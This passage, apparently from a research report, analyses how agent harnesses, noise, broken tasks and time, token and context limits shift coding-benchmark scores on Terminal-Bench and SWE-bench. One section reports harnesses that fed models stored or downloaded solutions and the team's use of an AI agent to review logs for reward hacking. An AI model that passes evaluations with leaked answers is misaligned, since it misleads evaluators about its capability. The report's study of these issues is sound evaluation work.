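A harness that suits the model may also reduce tool calls and running time without raising the score. In Arjmandi's test on private tasks, the developers' harnesses and the neutral deepagents had nearly equal pass rates. But Opus 4.8 made a median of about 45 tool calls per session in Anthropic's harness and 91 in deepagents, and its completed runs took 392 and 596 seconds, respectively. GPT-5.5 took 280 seconds in OpenAI's harness and 420 in deepagents. Training could explain these differences, but so could the developers' harnesses doing more with each call.

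### When nobody answers the agent

METR suspected that its unattended tests didn't suit shipped agents, which are designed to work with a user who can reply. Terminal-Bench has no such user either, so an agent that stops to ask which of two options the user prefers may end its attempt with the work half done. Terminus 2 was built for unattended tests, so it is less likely to encourage a model to stop and ask.

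This could explain Gemini 3 Pro's poor result in Gemini CLI, but no published analysis of the transcripts confirms it. Google may also have adjusted Gemini CLI for Gemini 3.1 Pro in a way that lowered the older model's score, since the team ran the test in May 2026, more than two months after the newer model's release. Rerunning Gemini 3 Pro in a version of Gemini CLI from late 2025 would test this second explanation.

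### Missing comparisons on the hardest tasks

The Terminal-Bench team has published no such pairs for the benchmark's harder versions. Its release chart for version 3.0 shows eight models, each in one harness, and the version 4.0 leaderboard has no pairs either. Snorkel AI's brief listing for version 4.1 has three entries and doesn't name any harness. Terminal-Bench-Science, a related benchmark of scientific work, has nine models, each in one harness. Version 2.1 does have pairs, but none for models newer than Fable 5, such as GPT-6 Astra, which has a single row.

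Grok 4.5 scored 17.8% on Terminal-Bench 3.0 in Cursor CLI and 12.4% on version 4.0 in Grok Build, its developer's own agent. The other six models listed for both versions each kept the same harness, and five of them improved. Grok Build may therefore be the weaker harness for Grok 4.5, but the tasks and time limits also changed between versions, and a drop of 5.4 points on so few tasks is weak evidence.

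The missing pairs matter because a harness can raise or lower scores more on harder tasks. Harder tasks take longer, so the agent has to manage more history and recover from more mistakes. Scores can also differ more on them than on version 2.1.

For some models, a second run in Terminus 2 would be cheap. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 58.2% on version 4.0 in Codex, and the full run cost about $600. With GPT-5.5 on version 2.1, the odds of success were 1.4 times as high in Codex CLI as in Terminus 2. If that ratio held for GPT-6.1 Sol on version 4.0, it would score about 50% in Terminus 2. A much lower score would suggest that the developer's agent matters more on hard tasks, and a score close to 58% would suggest that its advantage has mostly disappeared.

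## How much of the spread is noise, faulty tasks or leaked answers

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 4.3 points higher in Claude Code than in Terminus 2. This gap may have little to do with the design of the two harnesses, since luck, a badly configured test machine, broken tasks or leaked solutions could each produce one that size.

### The margin of error on one pair

Terminal-Bench lists the two scores as 78.9 ± 2.5 and 74.6 ± 2.4, based on five attempts at each of the 89 tasks. According to Snorkel AI, the ± on the version 2.0 leaderboard is a 95% confidence interval, and the same presumably holds for version 2.1. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the difference is

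√(2.5² + 2.4²) ≈ 3.5

The lead is therefore 4.3 ± 3.5 points, or between 0.8 and 7.8. Two equally good harnesses would rarely differ by that much through luck.

But the published margins are smaller than the simplest formula gives. If the 445 attempts in Claude Code were tosses of one weighted coin, the margin would be

1.96 × √(0.789 × 0.211 / 445) ≈ 3.8 points

The coin is a poor model because tasks differ in difficulty. A model passes some tasks every time and fails others every time, and rerunning those tasks changes nothing. If p_i is the chance of passing task i and p is the average of those chances, then

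p(1 − p) = average of p_i(1 − p_i) + variance of p_i

The first term on the right is luck within tasks, and the second is the difference in difficulty between tasks. Counting only the first term would give a margin of 2.5 points if luck within tasks made up about 43% of the total. The leaderboard page doesn't explain the calculation, so this is an inference.

If it's right, the ± covers only how much the score would vary if the team reran the same 89 tasks. An estimate of how well Opus 4.8 does on this kind of task in general also has to allow for the choice of tasks. On the same figures, that widens the margin on the 78.9% score from 2.5 points to about 7.

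### Comparing harnesses task by task

Both harnesses faced the same tasks, as in METR's comparisons, so most of the seven-point margin of error on each score cancels when the scores are compared. That margin alone therefore doesn't make a 4.3-point lead meaningless.

Suppose two harnesses, A and B, each make one attempt at 100 tasks. Both pass the same 70 and fail the same 20. A alone passes seven of the rest, and B alone passes the other three, so A leads by 77% to 73%. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives a margin of error of about 12 points on the difference. A paired comparison looks only at the ten tasks where the results differ, and its margin is about 6 points. To get the same precision without pairing, a tester would need almost four times as many tasks.

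The leaderboard gives only total scores for Opus 4.8, so readers can't use it to do the paired calculation. The margin of error for new tasks depends on how consistently Claude Code helps. If its advantage is the same on every task, the margin is still 3.5 points. If the model's chances of passing each task correlate at 0.9 between the two harnesses, the margin grows to about 4.7 points, which is more than the lead. Opus 4.8 probably scores higher with Claude Code than with Terminus 2 on these 89 tasks, but it might not on a different set of 89 tasks.

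The same caution applies to the nine OpenAI and Anthropic models that all scored higher in their developers' own agents. They took the same tasks, so a few tasks that happen to suit those agents could have contributed to all nine leads.

### Rerunning the same agent

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary by chance in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran three open models in two harnesses on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, repeating each combination of model, harness and temperature (how much randomness the model uses in choosing words) ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination.

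Attempts usually diverged early, often within the first few percent of their text. A slightly different first search can lead the model to a different file, and then to a different fix. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make the model always choose the most likely next word, didn't remove the variation. Small numerical differences in how the computers process requests are enough to change a word.

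The range of 2.2 to 6.0 points makes single runs seem less reliable than they are, because it compares the best of ten runs with the worst. The standard deviation was typically about 1.5 points, so two single runs of equally good harnesses would differ by 1.7 points on average and by less than 4.2 points 95% of the time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against treating such figures as universal constants, and testers should measure the variation in their own setup.

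Repeated runs can also show that a gap is real. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained in the harness R2E-Gym, averaged 34.4% over ten runs there and 31.4% over ten runs in nano-agent, a minimal harness the researchers wrote. That three-point difference is well beyond what noise would explain. But the model's worst run in R2E-Gym scored below its best in nano-agent, so a tester with one run of each could have ranked the two harnesses in the wrong order.

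Another model, Devstral-2, averaged 63.5% in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym. The gap is 28.6 points, give or take about 1.2, so it is almost certainly not due to luck. The scores don't show why Devstral-2 did worse in R2E-Gym, but it may have handled that harness's format badly.

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend calculating in advance how many runs a comparison needs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a tester needs about nine runs per harness for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference, but only two or three for a four-point difference. Most published comparisons of harnesses use fewer than nine runs per harness, so they can't reliably detect gaps of a point or two.

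### Picking the best and worst of many

Even equally good harnesses will get different scores by luck, and the spread tends to grow as more harnesses are compared. The table shows the average spread to expect from luck alone on Terminal-Bench, using the noise implied by the ±2.5 margin.

| Harnesses compared | Five attempts per task (points) | One attempt per task (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
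| 3 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 8.8 |

Claude Opus 4.6's scores on version 2.0 had a spread of 21.8 points across ten harnesses. If the harnesses were equally good, chance alone would produce a spread of only about four points.

Noise is a bigger concern for the seven older models that Zhao and colleagues ran in three harnesses. Luck alone would give them an average spread of about six points, compared with the almost ten observed. (The coin-toss formula gives eight or nine, but it ignores the fact that the harnesses mostly shared the same tasks.)

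Teams also choose what to submit. If a team tests 20 equally good versions of its harness with five attempts per task and reports the best result, that result will be about 2.4 points too high on average. Rerunning the winning version and reporting only the new score would remove this bias, but the new score would still include the benefit of having tuned the harness on the same tasks.

Scores at the top of a leaderboard have a similar bias, because an entry can rank highly through ability, luck or both. Snorkel AI lists 142 submissions for version 2.0, and the intervals of the top ten overlap heavily.

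A writer can also make a gain look larger by choosing a low baseline. Tensorlake's *ForgeCode* (2026), a company blog post, credits TongAgents with raising Gemini 3.1 Pro from 55% to 80.2%, a gain of 25 points. But the Terminal-Bench team measured the model at 61.3% in Gemini CLI and 63.0% in Terminus 2 on the same version of the benchmark. Against those baselines, the gain is 17 to 19 points, which is still large.

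### Memory, crashes and other infrastructure

In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and changed only the computing resources. Each task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. In the strictest of six setups, the system killed the container as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the loosest setup had no cap. The model's pass rate was six percentage points higher in the loosest setup than in the strictest.

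Raising the limit from the strict setup to three times the recommended resources cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% of attempts. The pass rate barely changed, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. When Anthropic then removed the cap, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, but the pass rate rose by almost four points because the extra memory let the model succeed with approaches that had been impossible before.

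One task, for example, involves fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network. Some AI models first install a large set of data-science packages, which can exhaust the memory before they write any code. Others implement the mathematics with Python's standard library and need far less memory. A tight memory limit therefore favours the second approach, even though both can work.

Six points is more than Claude Code's lead over Terminus 2 with Opus 4.8. The Terminal-Bench team ran both tests, so a large difference in resources is less likely. But Opus 4.8's score in mini-SWE-agent comes from Anthropic, so different machines could account for all of its 3.8-point lead over the team's Claude Code result.

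SWE-bench seems less sensitive. Anthropic gave the model up to five times the baseline memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, and the score rose by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below three points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. That threshold seems sensible for scores from different organisations, but too strict for a careful comparison on the same machines with many repeated runs.

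Gorinova and colleagues also cite a study by the AI company AI21 of more than 200,000 SWE-bench runs. They say that with the model and harness fixed, container resources, random seeds and the way testers organise the runs all made a material difference. They don't say how large the differences were, so their account adds little to Anthropic's measurements.

Even on identical machines, a faulty task environment can lower one harness's score. Buchanan and colleagues describe a repaired version of Terminal-Bench 2.0 by the Chinese developer Z.ai. Claude Code had crashed because the original containers lacked a small software package. After Z.ai added the package and made other changes to the environments, Claude Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code rose from 52.4% to 57.9%. A tester who hadn't noticed the crashes could have attributed the 5.5-point difference to the harness's prompts or context management.

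*Before You Score the Model, Score the Benchmark*, from the Centre for Software Excellence, reports a similar problem with OpenHands on SWE-bench. OpenHands copied the project to a new folder, but the tests kept running against the old one, so even a perfect fix would go untested. The Centre's researchers worked around the fault, but an evaluator who missed it would have reported a large harness effect.

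Testers also have to decide how to count attempts that crash. In an analysis of failures on Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues excluded the roughly 27% of attempts that ended in infrastructure errors, such as interrupted model calls and sandbox crashes. If 10% of attempts crash in one harness and 5% in another, and the model passes 75% of the rest in both, counting crashes as failures creates a gap of almost four points.

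Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the resource limits for version 4.0. The team first ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources, then chose limits that didn't affect the final scores. Nobody has compared harnesses on version 4.0 yet, but such comparisons should be less noisy than on 3.0 because it has fewer timeouts and errors.

### Repairing 28 tasks

A faulty task can reject a correct solution or accept a wrong one. The Terminal-Bench team repaired 28 tasks for version 2.1. In 16 of them, the instructions did not match the tests. In 12, something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a website. Eight had problems with their environment or resources, and some had more than one kind of fault.

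Buchanan and colleagues compared results before and after the repairs for 19 agents. Five tasks account for most of the improvement:

| Task | Version 2.0 (%) | Version 2.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | 5.0 | 80.0 |
| caffe-cifar-10 | 5.0 | 69.2 |
| polyglot-rust-c | 5.0 | 66.7 |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | 15.0 | 66.7 |
| sam-cell-seg | 0.0 | 53.3 |

The old tests had often rejected valid solutions to these tasks. Repairing the five adds about 3.4 points to an average agent's score, out of a total gain of about 4.2 from all 28. But some pass rates fell. The rate for a document-formatting task dropped from 53.3% to 36.7%, because the old tests had no correct reference to compare the output with and accepted work that the repaired tests reject.

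A task that no agent can pass reduces the measured gap between harnesses, as does a task whose fix the model has memorised. If five of 89 tasks were impossible, a true spread of 10 points would appear as 9.4. Epoch AI once estimated that 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified tasks contain errors, and these tasks would have a similarly small effect if every harness failed them.

The actual changes on Terminal-Bench were larger. The next table uses the scores that Snorkel AI reproduces from the team's comparison. A positive number means the developer's own agent beat Terminus 2.

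| Model | Lead on version 2.0 (points) | Lead on version 2.1 (points) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −4.9 | +6.3 | +11.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +20.0 | +29.2 | +9.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −4.3 | +2.7 | +7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +3.9 | +7.0 | +3.1 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | +8.6 | +10.6 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | +20.9 | +22.5 | +1.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −1.7 | −3.6 | −1.9 |

The average gap between harnesses, ignoring which was ahead, grew from 9.2 to 11.7 points once the faults were gone. Supporters of the second view might have expected it to shrink. Faulty tasks may have been hiding some of the difference.

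Each change in the gap between two harnesses depends on four scores, so its margin of error is roughly 5.6 points. GPT-5.3-Codex's score rose from 73.3% to 79.1% in Codex CLI and from 64.7% to 68.5% in Terminus 2. The gap therefore widened by two points, which is well within that margin. The changes for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash are harder to attribute to chance.

The strangest case is Opus 4.6, which rose from 58.0% to 70.1% in Claude Code, or about 11 more tasks, but only from 62.9% to 63.8% in Terminus 2, or less than one. The five tasks above alone gave an average agent 3.4 points, so in Terminus 2 Opus 4.6 must either have gained much less from those repairs or have scored lower on other tasks. Updates to Claude Code between the two runs might also have raised its score there. Comparing the score changes on the 28 repaired tasks and the 61 unchanged ones would help separate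 these explanations, because the repairs could not have raised scores on the unchanged tasks.

The repairs also affect the 21.8-point gap between Opus 4.6 in ForgeCode and in Claude Code. Buchanan and colleagues fitted a line to the scores of the 19 agents:

score on 2.1 = 2.1 + 1.04 × score on 2.0

The line predicts that ForgeCode would rise from 79.8% to about 85% on the repaired tasks, which would put it about 15 points ahead of Claude Code. This estimate is rough, because the line underpredicts Claude Code's own score by more than seven points. But it suggests that the faults exaggerated this gap, even though they didn't exaggerate gaps in general.

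Repairs to a task can favour one harness. Z.ai added a note to five tasks telling the agent not to use the Read tool on images or PDFs, which is advice for a particular harness. When a task's instructions and test disagreed, Z.ai tended to add the test's requirements to the instructions, which gives the agent part of the answer. Version 2.1 more often relaxed the test to accept any correct solution, and made no changes for specific harnesses.

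The repairs barely changed the overall ranking. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order, and no agent moved more than three places. A leaderboard can therefore rank agents reliably overall but still be misleading about how much one model gains from a better harness.

### Solutions supplied by the harness

In an undated notice, the Terminal-Bench team reported that some submissions had given the model answers or other information it wasn't supposed to have. One harness contained stored solutions, and its makers apologised publicly. Another uploaded each task's tests along with the agent, and its makers said this was accidental. The team removed both from the leaderboard and invited the second harness's makers to resubmit.

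ForgeCode, which held the top score among the Opus 4.6 harnesses, was a less extreme case. It starts each task by writing a file of notes for the model, and in multiple trials those notes included a solution it had downloaded from the internet. The team set those trials' scores to zero but left the submission on the leaderboard.

The rescoring probably explains why sources disagree about ForgeCode's score with Opus 4.6. Tensorlake gives 81.8%, while Codesota's *ForgeCode / Claude Opus 4.6* records 79.8% on 27 April 2026, the figure Gorinova and colleagues also use. With five attempts per task, a two-point drop equals about nine of the 445 attempts. ForgeCode's lead over Claude Code would have been 23.8 points without the correction, so the known leaks account for only a small part of that lead.

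Tensorlake also gives 81.8% for ForgeCode with GPT-5.4, and the score is the same in Codesota's later list. The reviewers either found no copied solutions in those trials or hadn't reviewed them. The notice doesn't list the models used in the affected trials.

The team now requires a full log of every passing attempt and uses an AI agent to check the logs for reward hacking. An attempt that relied on a solution found online scores zero. If the harness's makers gave it task-specific help or changed the benchmark in its favour, the team removes the whole submission. Submitters can challenge a finding.

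Review can change a score much more than it did for ForgeCode. A public Codex submission for GPT-5.6 Sol on version 2.1 lost 7.2 points after review, almost twice Claude Code's lead over Terminus 2 with Opus 4.8. The US standards agency NIST expects that cheating may become a larger threat as models get better at finding new ways to cheat. A comparison of two harnesses should therefore use attempts that went through the same review. Otherwise, one harness may score higher only because nobody checked its attempts for copied answers.

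## How much of the spread comes from limits on time, tokens and context

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.4 mini passes 66.1% of attempts in Codex CLI and 36.9% in Terminus 2. The gap is too large to be luck. Terminus 2 may make many of the tasks impossible for the model, or the model may have run out of time while still working on them. A tester can separate these explanations by raising the time limit and running both harnesses again.

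### Codex CLI and Terminus 2 with 32 times as long

Buchanan and colleagues raised the time limit for OpenAI's models to 32 times the standard one, though an agent could stop as soon as it finished. The longer limit closed GPT-5.4's gap of about 20 points and cut GPT-5.4 mini's from about 30 points to about five.

In their ICML abstract, Buchanan and colleagues wrote that a larger budget closes a gap of up to 29.9 points, and called the effect "wall-clock-bound rather than capability-bound". That is slightly too strong, because the model with the 29.9-point gap is the one that still had a gap, of five points, with the larger budget. If each harness made one attempt per task, the margin of error on the difference would be about eight points, so the remaining five could be chance. With five attempts per task, the margin would be about 3.5 points, and chance would be a less likely explanation.

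Different reasoning settings probably don't explain the original gaps, because the GPT-5.4 models ran at the same reasoning effort in both harnesses. Trouble with Terminus 2's text format might still have contributed by slowing the models down, because a malformed request wastes a turn without making the task impossible.

The comparison has only two time limits, so it doesn't show how much longer Terminus 2 needed than Codex CLI, or whether Claude Code's smaller leads over Terminus 2 would disappear with more time.

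Timeouts were common in Claude Code too, ending 68% of its failed attempts at the standard limit, compared with 18% in Gemini CLI. The models Buchanan and colleagues tested averaged about 62% in each agent, so timeouts account for roughly 26 percentage points of lost score in Claude Code and seven in Gemini CLI. More time would recover only part of that, because some of the attempts would have failed anyway.

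Guo and colleagues note that official Terminal-Bench 2.0 submissions can't change the time limits. Every harness in the 21.8-point spread for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore had the same time limits, and ForgeCode may have beaten Claude Code partly by working faster.

A slow model can lose points in the same way. Anthropic reported 82% for Claude Mythos Preview in Terminus 2 at the standard limits of version 2.0, and 92.1% with a four-hour limit, about four times the usual. The second test also used repaired tasks. The repairs added about four points to an average agent's score, so the extra time probably explains only part of the ten-point gain.

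For GPT-6 Astra, the gap between harnesses may have disappeared without extra time. Snorkel AI lists it at 87.4% in Codex CLI, and Vals AI lists it at 87.27% in Terminus 2. But different organisations ran the two tests and may have used different limits.

### How a harness uses up its budget

Some harnesses take longer per step. When Liu and Han ran models on their own servers, each step took about twice as long in Claude Code because its requests made poor use of the servers' cache, so they doubled its time limit. With equal limits, the caching problem could have been mistaken for a difference in the model's ability.

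An invented example shows the effect on scores. Suppose a model can solve 80 of 100 tasks if it gets enough turns. Of those 80 tasks, 40 take 20 turns each, 20 take 40 turns, 12 take 80 turns, and 8 take 160 turns. A turn lasts 30 seconds in harness A and 60 seconds in harness B.

| Time limit | Solved in A | Solved in B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 40 minutes | 72 | 60 | 12 |
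| 80 minutes | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| 160 minutes | 80 | 80 | 0 |

Harness B doesn't make any task impossible, yet a tester using the 20-minute limit would find a 20-point gap. In general terms,

score = c × F(b / t)

Here b is the time limit, t is the time per turn, and c is the share of all tasks that the model could solve in that harness with unlimited turns. F(n) is the fraction of those tasks that the model finishes within n turns. Raising b brings F closer to 1 but doesn't change c. If harness B also lacked a tool that five of the tasks required, its score would level off at 75%, and five points of the gap would remain at any time limit. The five points left for GPT-5.4 mini could come from a difference in c.

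Real harnesses also differ in how many turns they need, which affects token budgets as well as time. Liu and Han measured the system prompt and tool definitions that a harness sends with every step. These come to 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Code looks by far the most expensive of the three, but with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks, it took 104 steps and mini-SWE-agent took 141. If each step adds k tokens to the history and neither harness shortens it, the total input is:

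- Claude Code: 104 × 16,600 + 5,460k
- mini-SWE-agent: 141 × 800 + 10,011k

mini-SWE-agent's total is higher once each step adds more than about 355 tokens, which a modest test log would exceed. In the actual runs, mini-SWE-agent did use the most tokens.

A time limit on individual commands can also waste turns. Under mini-SWE-agent's 30-second limit in the SWE-Bench Pro V2 tests, a model has to run a five-minute test suite in the background and check later whether it has finished. Each check is another call to the model that includes the conversation history. Dan and colleagues recorded agents waiting for such jobs.

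### Small context windows

The context window, the amount of text a model can read at once, also affects harnesses unequally. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis compared two versions of one harness running Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks with 480 seconds per attempt.

The control version kept the full conversation and stopped when this no longer fit in the context window. The other version began shortening old tool results once the window was half full. It kept the four newest results whole and only the beginning and end of older ones, cutting more as they aged. In one attempt, it shortened a result from 26,684 characters to 512. It also checked for stalled work, such as a command that kept failing in the same way, and prompted the model to try something else.

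| Context window (tokens) | Solved by control | Solved with shortening and stall detection | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 | +17.2 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 | +6.5 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 | −0.6 |

The control version solved 59 fewer tasks with the smallest context window than with the largest, and the modified harness recovered 29 of those. With the largest window, fewer than 1% of attempts ran out of context, and the two versions scored close to each other. The 95% interval for the difference between them at that size runs from −5.9 to +4.7 points, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

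Three other open models also solved more tasks with the modified harness at the smallest context window. Devstral had the largest gain, from 22 to 53 tasks. Nemotron had the smallest, from 16 to 25, which could be due to chance.

The modified harness used more resources than the control version. With Qwen3.6 at the smallest window, it took about twice as many turns and used more than twice as many prompt tokens, mostly because it kept going after the control version had stopped. Lewis didn't vary the time limit and excluded 18 tasks that lacked results from both versions within 480 seconds, so the experiment is good evidence about context but weak evidence about time. The control version is also a low baseline, since Claude Code and OpenCode both shorten long histories automatically.

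Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, found a similar pattern across more window sizes. They built a harness that could run with or without context management, and tested four open models with up to 300 steps per task. The table gives the average advantage of context management.

| Context window (tokens) | SWE-bench Verified (points) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (points) |
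|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 35.7 | 9.5 |
| 64,000 | 15.9 | 7.5 |
| 96,000 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| 128,000 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Context management eliminated overflows on SWE-bench, which otherwise occurred in 78.7% of attempts with the smallest context window and 8.7% with the largest. Deleting old tool results led to about the same scores as having the model summarise the history. Letting models retrieve deleted results didn't help, because they rarely did so.

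Many current models have windows of 200,000 tokens or more, so overflow should explain less of the spread in ordinary tests. Even when overflow happens, it may not lower the score much. With Qwen3.8-27B on 45 hard tasks, Liu and Han found that mini-SWE-agent lost 11 attempts to overflow, while Claude Code and OpenCode lost at most one each. But most of the 11 were on tasks that the model also failed in the other two harnesses.

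### When more tokens changed nothing

METR similarly worried that its limit of 8 million tokens per attempt, the same as in its own harness, might be too low for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. It plotted the score at each level of token use, counting attempts that hadn't finished by that point as failures. If the budget is ample, the curve should level off before the limit. Claude Code's curve leveled off less than METR wanted, so METR reran the test with 32 million tokens. The preliminary time horizon barely changed.

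A rising curve doesn't prove that an agent needs a larger budget. METR's version of Claude Code gave the model a count of its remaining tokens, and a model with that information may keep checking its work until it nears the limit. Such an attempt counts as a failure at every earlier point on the curve, even if the model already had the right answer.

The same problem affects a calculation by Liu and Han, who cut finished attempts short and rescored them as if every harness had the same token budget. The agents hadn't run under that budget and might have finished sooner if they had been told about it, so a live test with that budget could give different scores.

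METR's result is compatible with the Terminal-Bench experiment, because Opus 4.5 may already have had all the tokens it could use, while GPT-5.4 in Terminus 2 was still running out of time. METR tested only one model with the larger budget, and that budget was for tokens rather than time, so its result doesn't show how a longer deadline would affect Terminal-Bench scores.

A long attempt does not necessarily need a higher limit. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues found that the median failed attempt produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as many output tokens as the median successful one with the same model and harness. In many of the failed attempts, the agent may have spent longer on an approach that wasn't working.

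### Differences that a larger budget leaves

Extra time doesn't help an agent whose attempts end early for other reasons. Fan and colleagues replaced their harness's tools for reading, searching and editing files with a plain command line, keeping the context window at 128,000 tokens. On Terminal-Bench, the smallest model, Nemotron-3 30B, kept calling tools that no longer existed, which ended 66% of its attempts. The average attempt fell from 71 turns to 15, and the pass rate fell from 13.5% to 3.4%.

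Mistral Medium 3.5, a stronger model, dropped from 68.6% to 45.4% on SWE-bench Verified after the same change. It edited no files in about a third of its attempts, compared with 1.2% with the full set of tools. But the largest Nemotron model improved from 65.8% to 69.4% with only a command line, so the best set of tools depends on the model.

A harness can also keep a weak model from stopping before it has edited any code. When Fan and colleagues removed the planning tool and its instructions, the share of SWE-bench attempts that Nemotron-3 30B ended without making an edit rose from 27.8% to 68.6%, and its pass rate fell from 25.2% to 13.6%. The model had plenty of budget left in these attempts, so a larger budget wouldn't have changed much.

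Sometimes the overall budget is large enough but one limit is too tight. That may be why Qwen3.8-27B did worse in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses that Liu and Han tested. None of its OpenCode attempts on their larger set of tasks ran out of time. Some did on the 45 hardest tasks, but a longer time limit that removed every timeout changed the number of passes by only one.

The more likely cause was the limit on the length of a single response. It ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts on the larger set, and 33 of those failed. Claude Code hit its response limit in 52 attempts, but it prompted the model to continue. Liu and Han then raised OpenCode's limit and reran the affected tasks. Passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, though the improvement could be due to chance. If it is real, a tester could fix much of the problem by changing one setting, but would first have to find out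 which limit was ending the attempts.

Timeouts are now rare on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but according to the benchmark's notes, some attempts still end because the model exceeds its maximum output length. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the models affected, used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

Longer time limits don't eliminate every failure. In the tests with up to 32 times the standard limit, Buchanan and colleagues also measured coverage, the chance that at least one of several attempts at a task succeeds. Gemma 4 31B in Terminus 2 solved more tasks as its time limit increased, but its coverage levelled off below GPT-5.4's when few attempts were still timing out. More time in Terminus 2 would probably not help Gemma much, but a different harness might.

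## Whether one harness can stand as a capability ceiling

When Gemma's coverage levels off in Terminus 2, the tester has found a limit on what Gemma can do in that harness. A claim that Gemma can't solve a task has to hold in the other available harnesses too.

### From a low score to an inability claim

The case against relying on one harness goes like this:

1. If a model fairly scores 78% in one harness, its capability ceiling is at least 78%.
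2. Anyone who claims that the model can't reach a threshold is claiming that its ceiling lies below that threshold.
3. A score below the threshold therefore supports the claim only if there is also a reason to think that no other available harness would add enough to cross it.

Let T be the threshold and d the most that any other harness could add. With s(m, h) as before, the claim holds when

s(m, h) + d < T

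The test measures s, but the value of d has to come from somewhere else.

The first premise needs the word "fairly", because a pass that relied on a solution found online isn't evidence of ability. The score is also only an estimate, so the true pass rate may be slightly lower. Otherwise the premise is hard to dispute, and METR accepts it for its own results. Starace (2026) notes in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* that METR, in its original paper on time horizons, treats its figures as reasonable lower bounds because better elicitation can make a very large difference.

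One harness can still be enough when the score is far from the threshold. If a model passes 5% of a test with a threshold of 80%, another harness would have to add 75 points. In a study that Liu and Han cite, even a harness with only a minimal connection to its benchmark lowered the model's score by less than that, 54 points. A fair score above the threshold is also enough, whichever harness the model used. Scores slightly below the threshold are harder to judge.

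### GPT-5.5 and a threshold of 80%

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can pass 80% of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Terminal-Bench lists GPT-5.5 at 78.2% ± 2.4 in Terminus 2 and 83.4% ± 2.2 in Codex CLI. A tester who used only Terminus 2 would report the model as below the threshold, even though it scored above it in Codex CLI.

The Terminus 2 interval runs from 75.8% to 80.6%, which includes the threshold. METR (2024) covers this case in an example protocol for testing whether models could cause harm autonomously. The tester either reruns all the tasks until the 95% interval lies entirely below the threshold or treats the model as above it. Repeated checking creates extra chances to stop on a lucky result, so METR also asks for a correction for stopping early.

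Ten attempts per task instead of five would cut the margin of error from 2.4 points to about 1.7. If the score stayed at 78.2%, the interval would run from 76.5% to 79.9%, just below the 80% threshold before any correction. The tester would have good evidence that GPT-5.5 scores below 80% in Terminus 2, but the interval for Codex CLI starts at 81.2%. Extra runs in Terminus 2 make the estimate of s more precise but don't improve the estimate of d.

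### Tasks solved in only one harness

GPT-5.5's better score across the two harnesses is 83.4%. That may still understate what the model can do for a user who can try both, because it may solve some tasks only in Terminus 2. The share of tasks solved in at least one harness is always at least as high as the best single-harness score.

Dan and colleagues show the difference with results from SWE-Bench Pro V2, reporting how many of its 642 tasks each model solved in one harness but not in another. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

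| Model | Solved only in mini-SWE-agent | Solved only in Pi | Better of the two (%) | Solved in either (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 15 | 21 | 96.6 | 98.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 20 | 10 | 97.5 | 99.1 |
| Inkling | 64 | 27 | 89.9 | 94.1 |

GLM-5.3 solved all but seven tasks in at least one of the two harnesses. Inkling did clearly worse in Pi than in mini-SWE-agent, but in Pi it still solved 27 tasks that it had failed in mini-SWE-agent.

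Luck could explain all 36 tasks on which GLM-5.3's results differed between the two harnesses, so these differences don't show that each harness lets the model solve tasks it can't solve in the other. The study counted one attempt per task in each harness, and a second attempt in the same harness would also have solved some tasks that the first one missed. If a model's chance of passing task i is p_i, two attempts in one harness give different results with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i). GLM-5.3 passed about 96% of tasks in each harness. If it were certain to pass or certain to fail each task, two runs in a single harness would never disagree. If it had a 96% chance of passing every task, they would disagree on about 48 tasks, which is more than the 36 observed across the two harnesses.

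Dan and colleagues' significance test (p = 0.41) checks whether 15 and 21 are far enough apart to show that one harness is better overall. It can't show whether all 36 differences were luck or whether 15 tasks really needed mini-SWE-agent and 21 really needed Pi, because the result would be the same in both cases.

The missing control is a second run in the same harness. Suppose GLM-5.3 ran again in mini-SWE-agent and solved 14 of the tasks it had missed the first time. Switching to Pi solved 21, so only about seven of those would be to Pi's credit. As a formula:

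gain from harness B = tasks solved in A or B − tasks solved in two attempts in A

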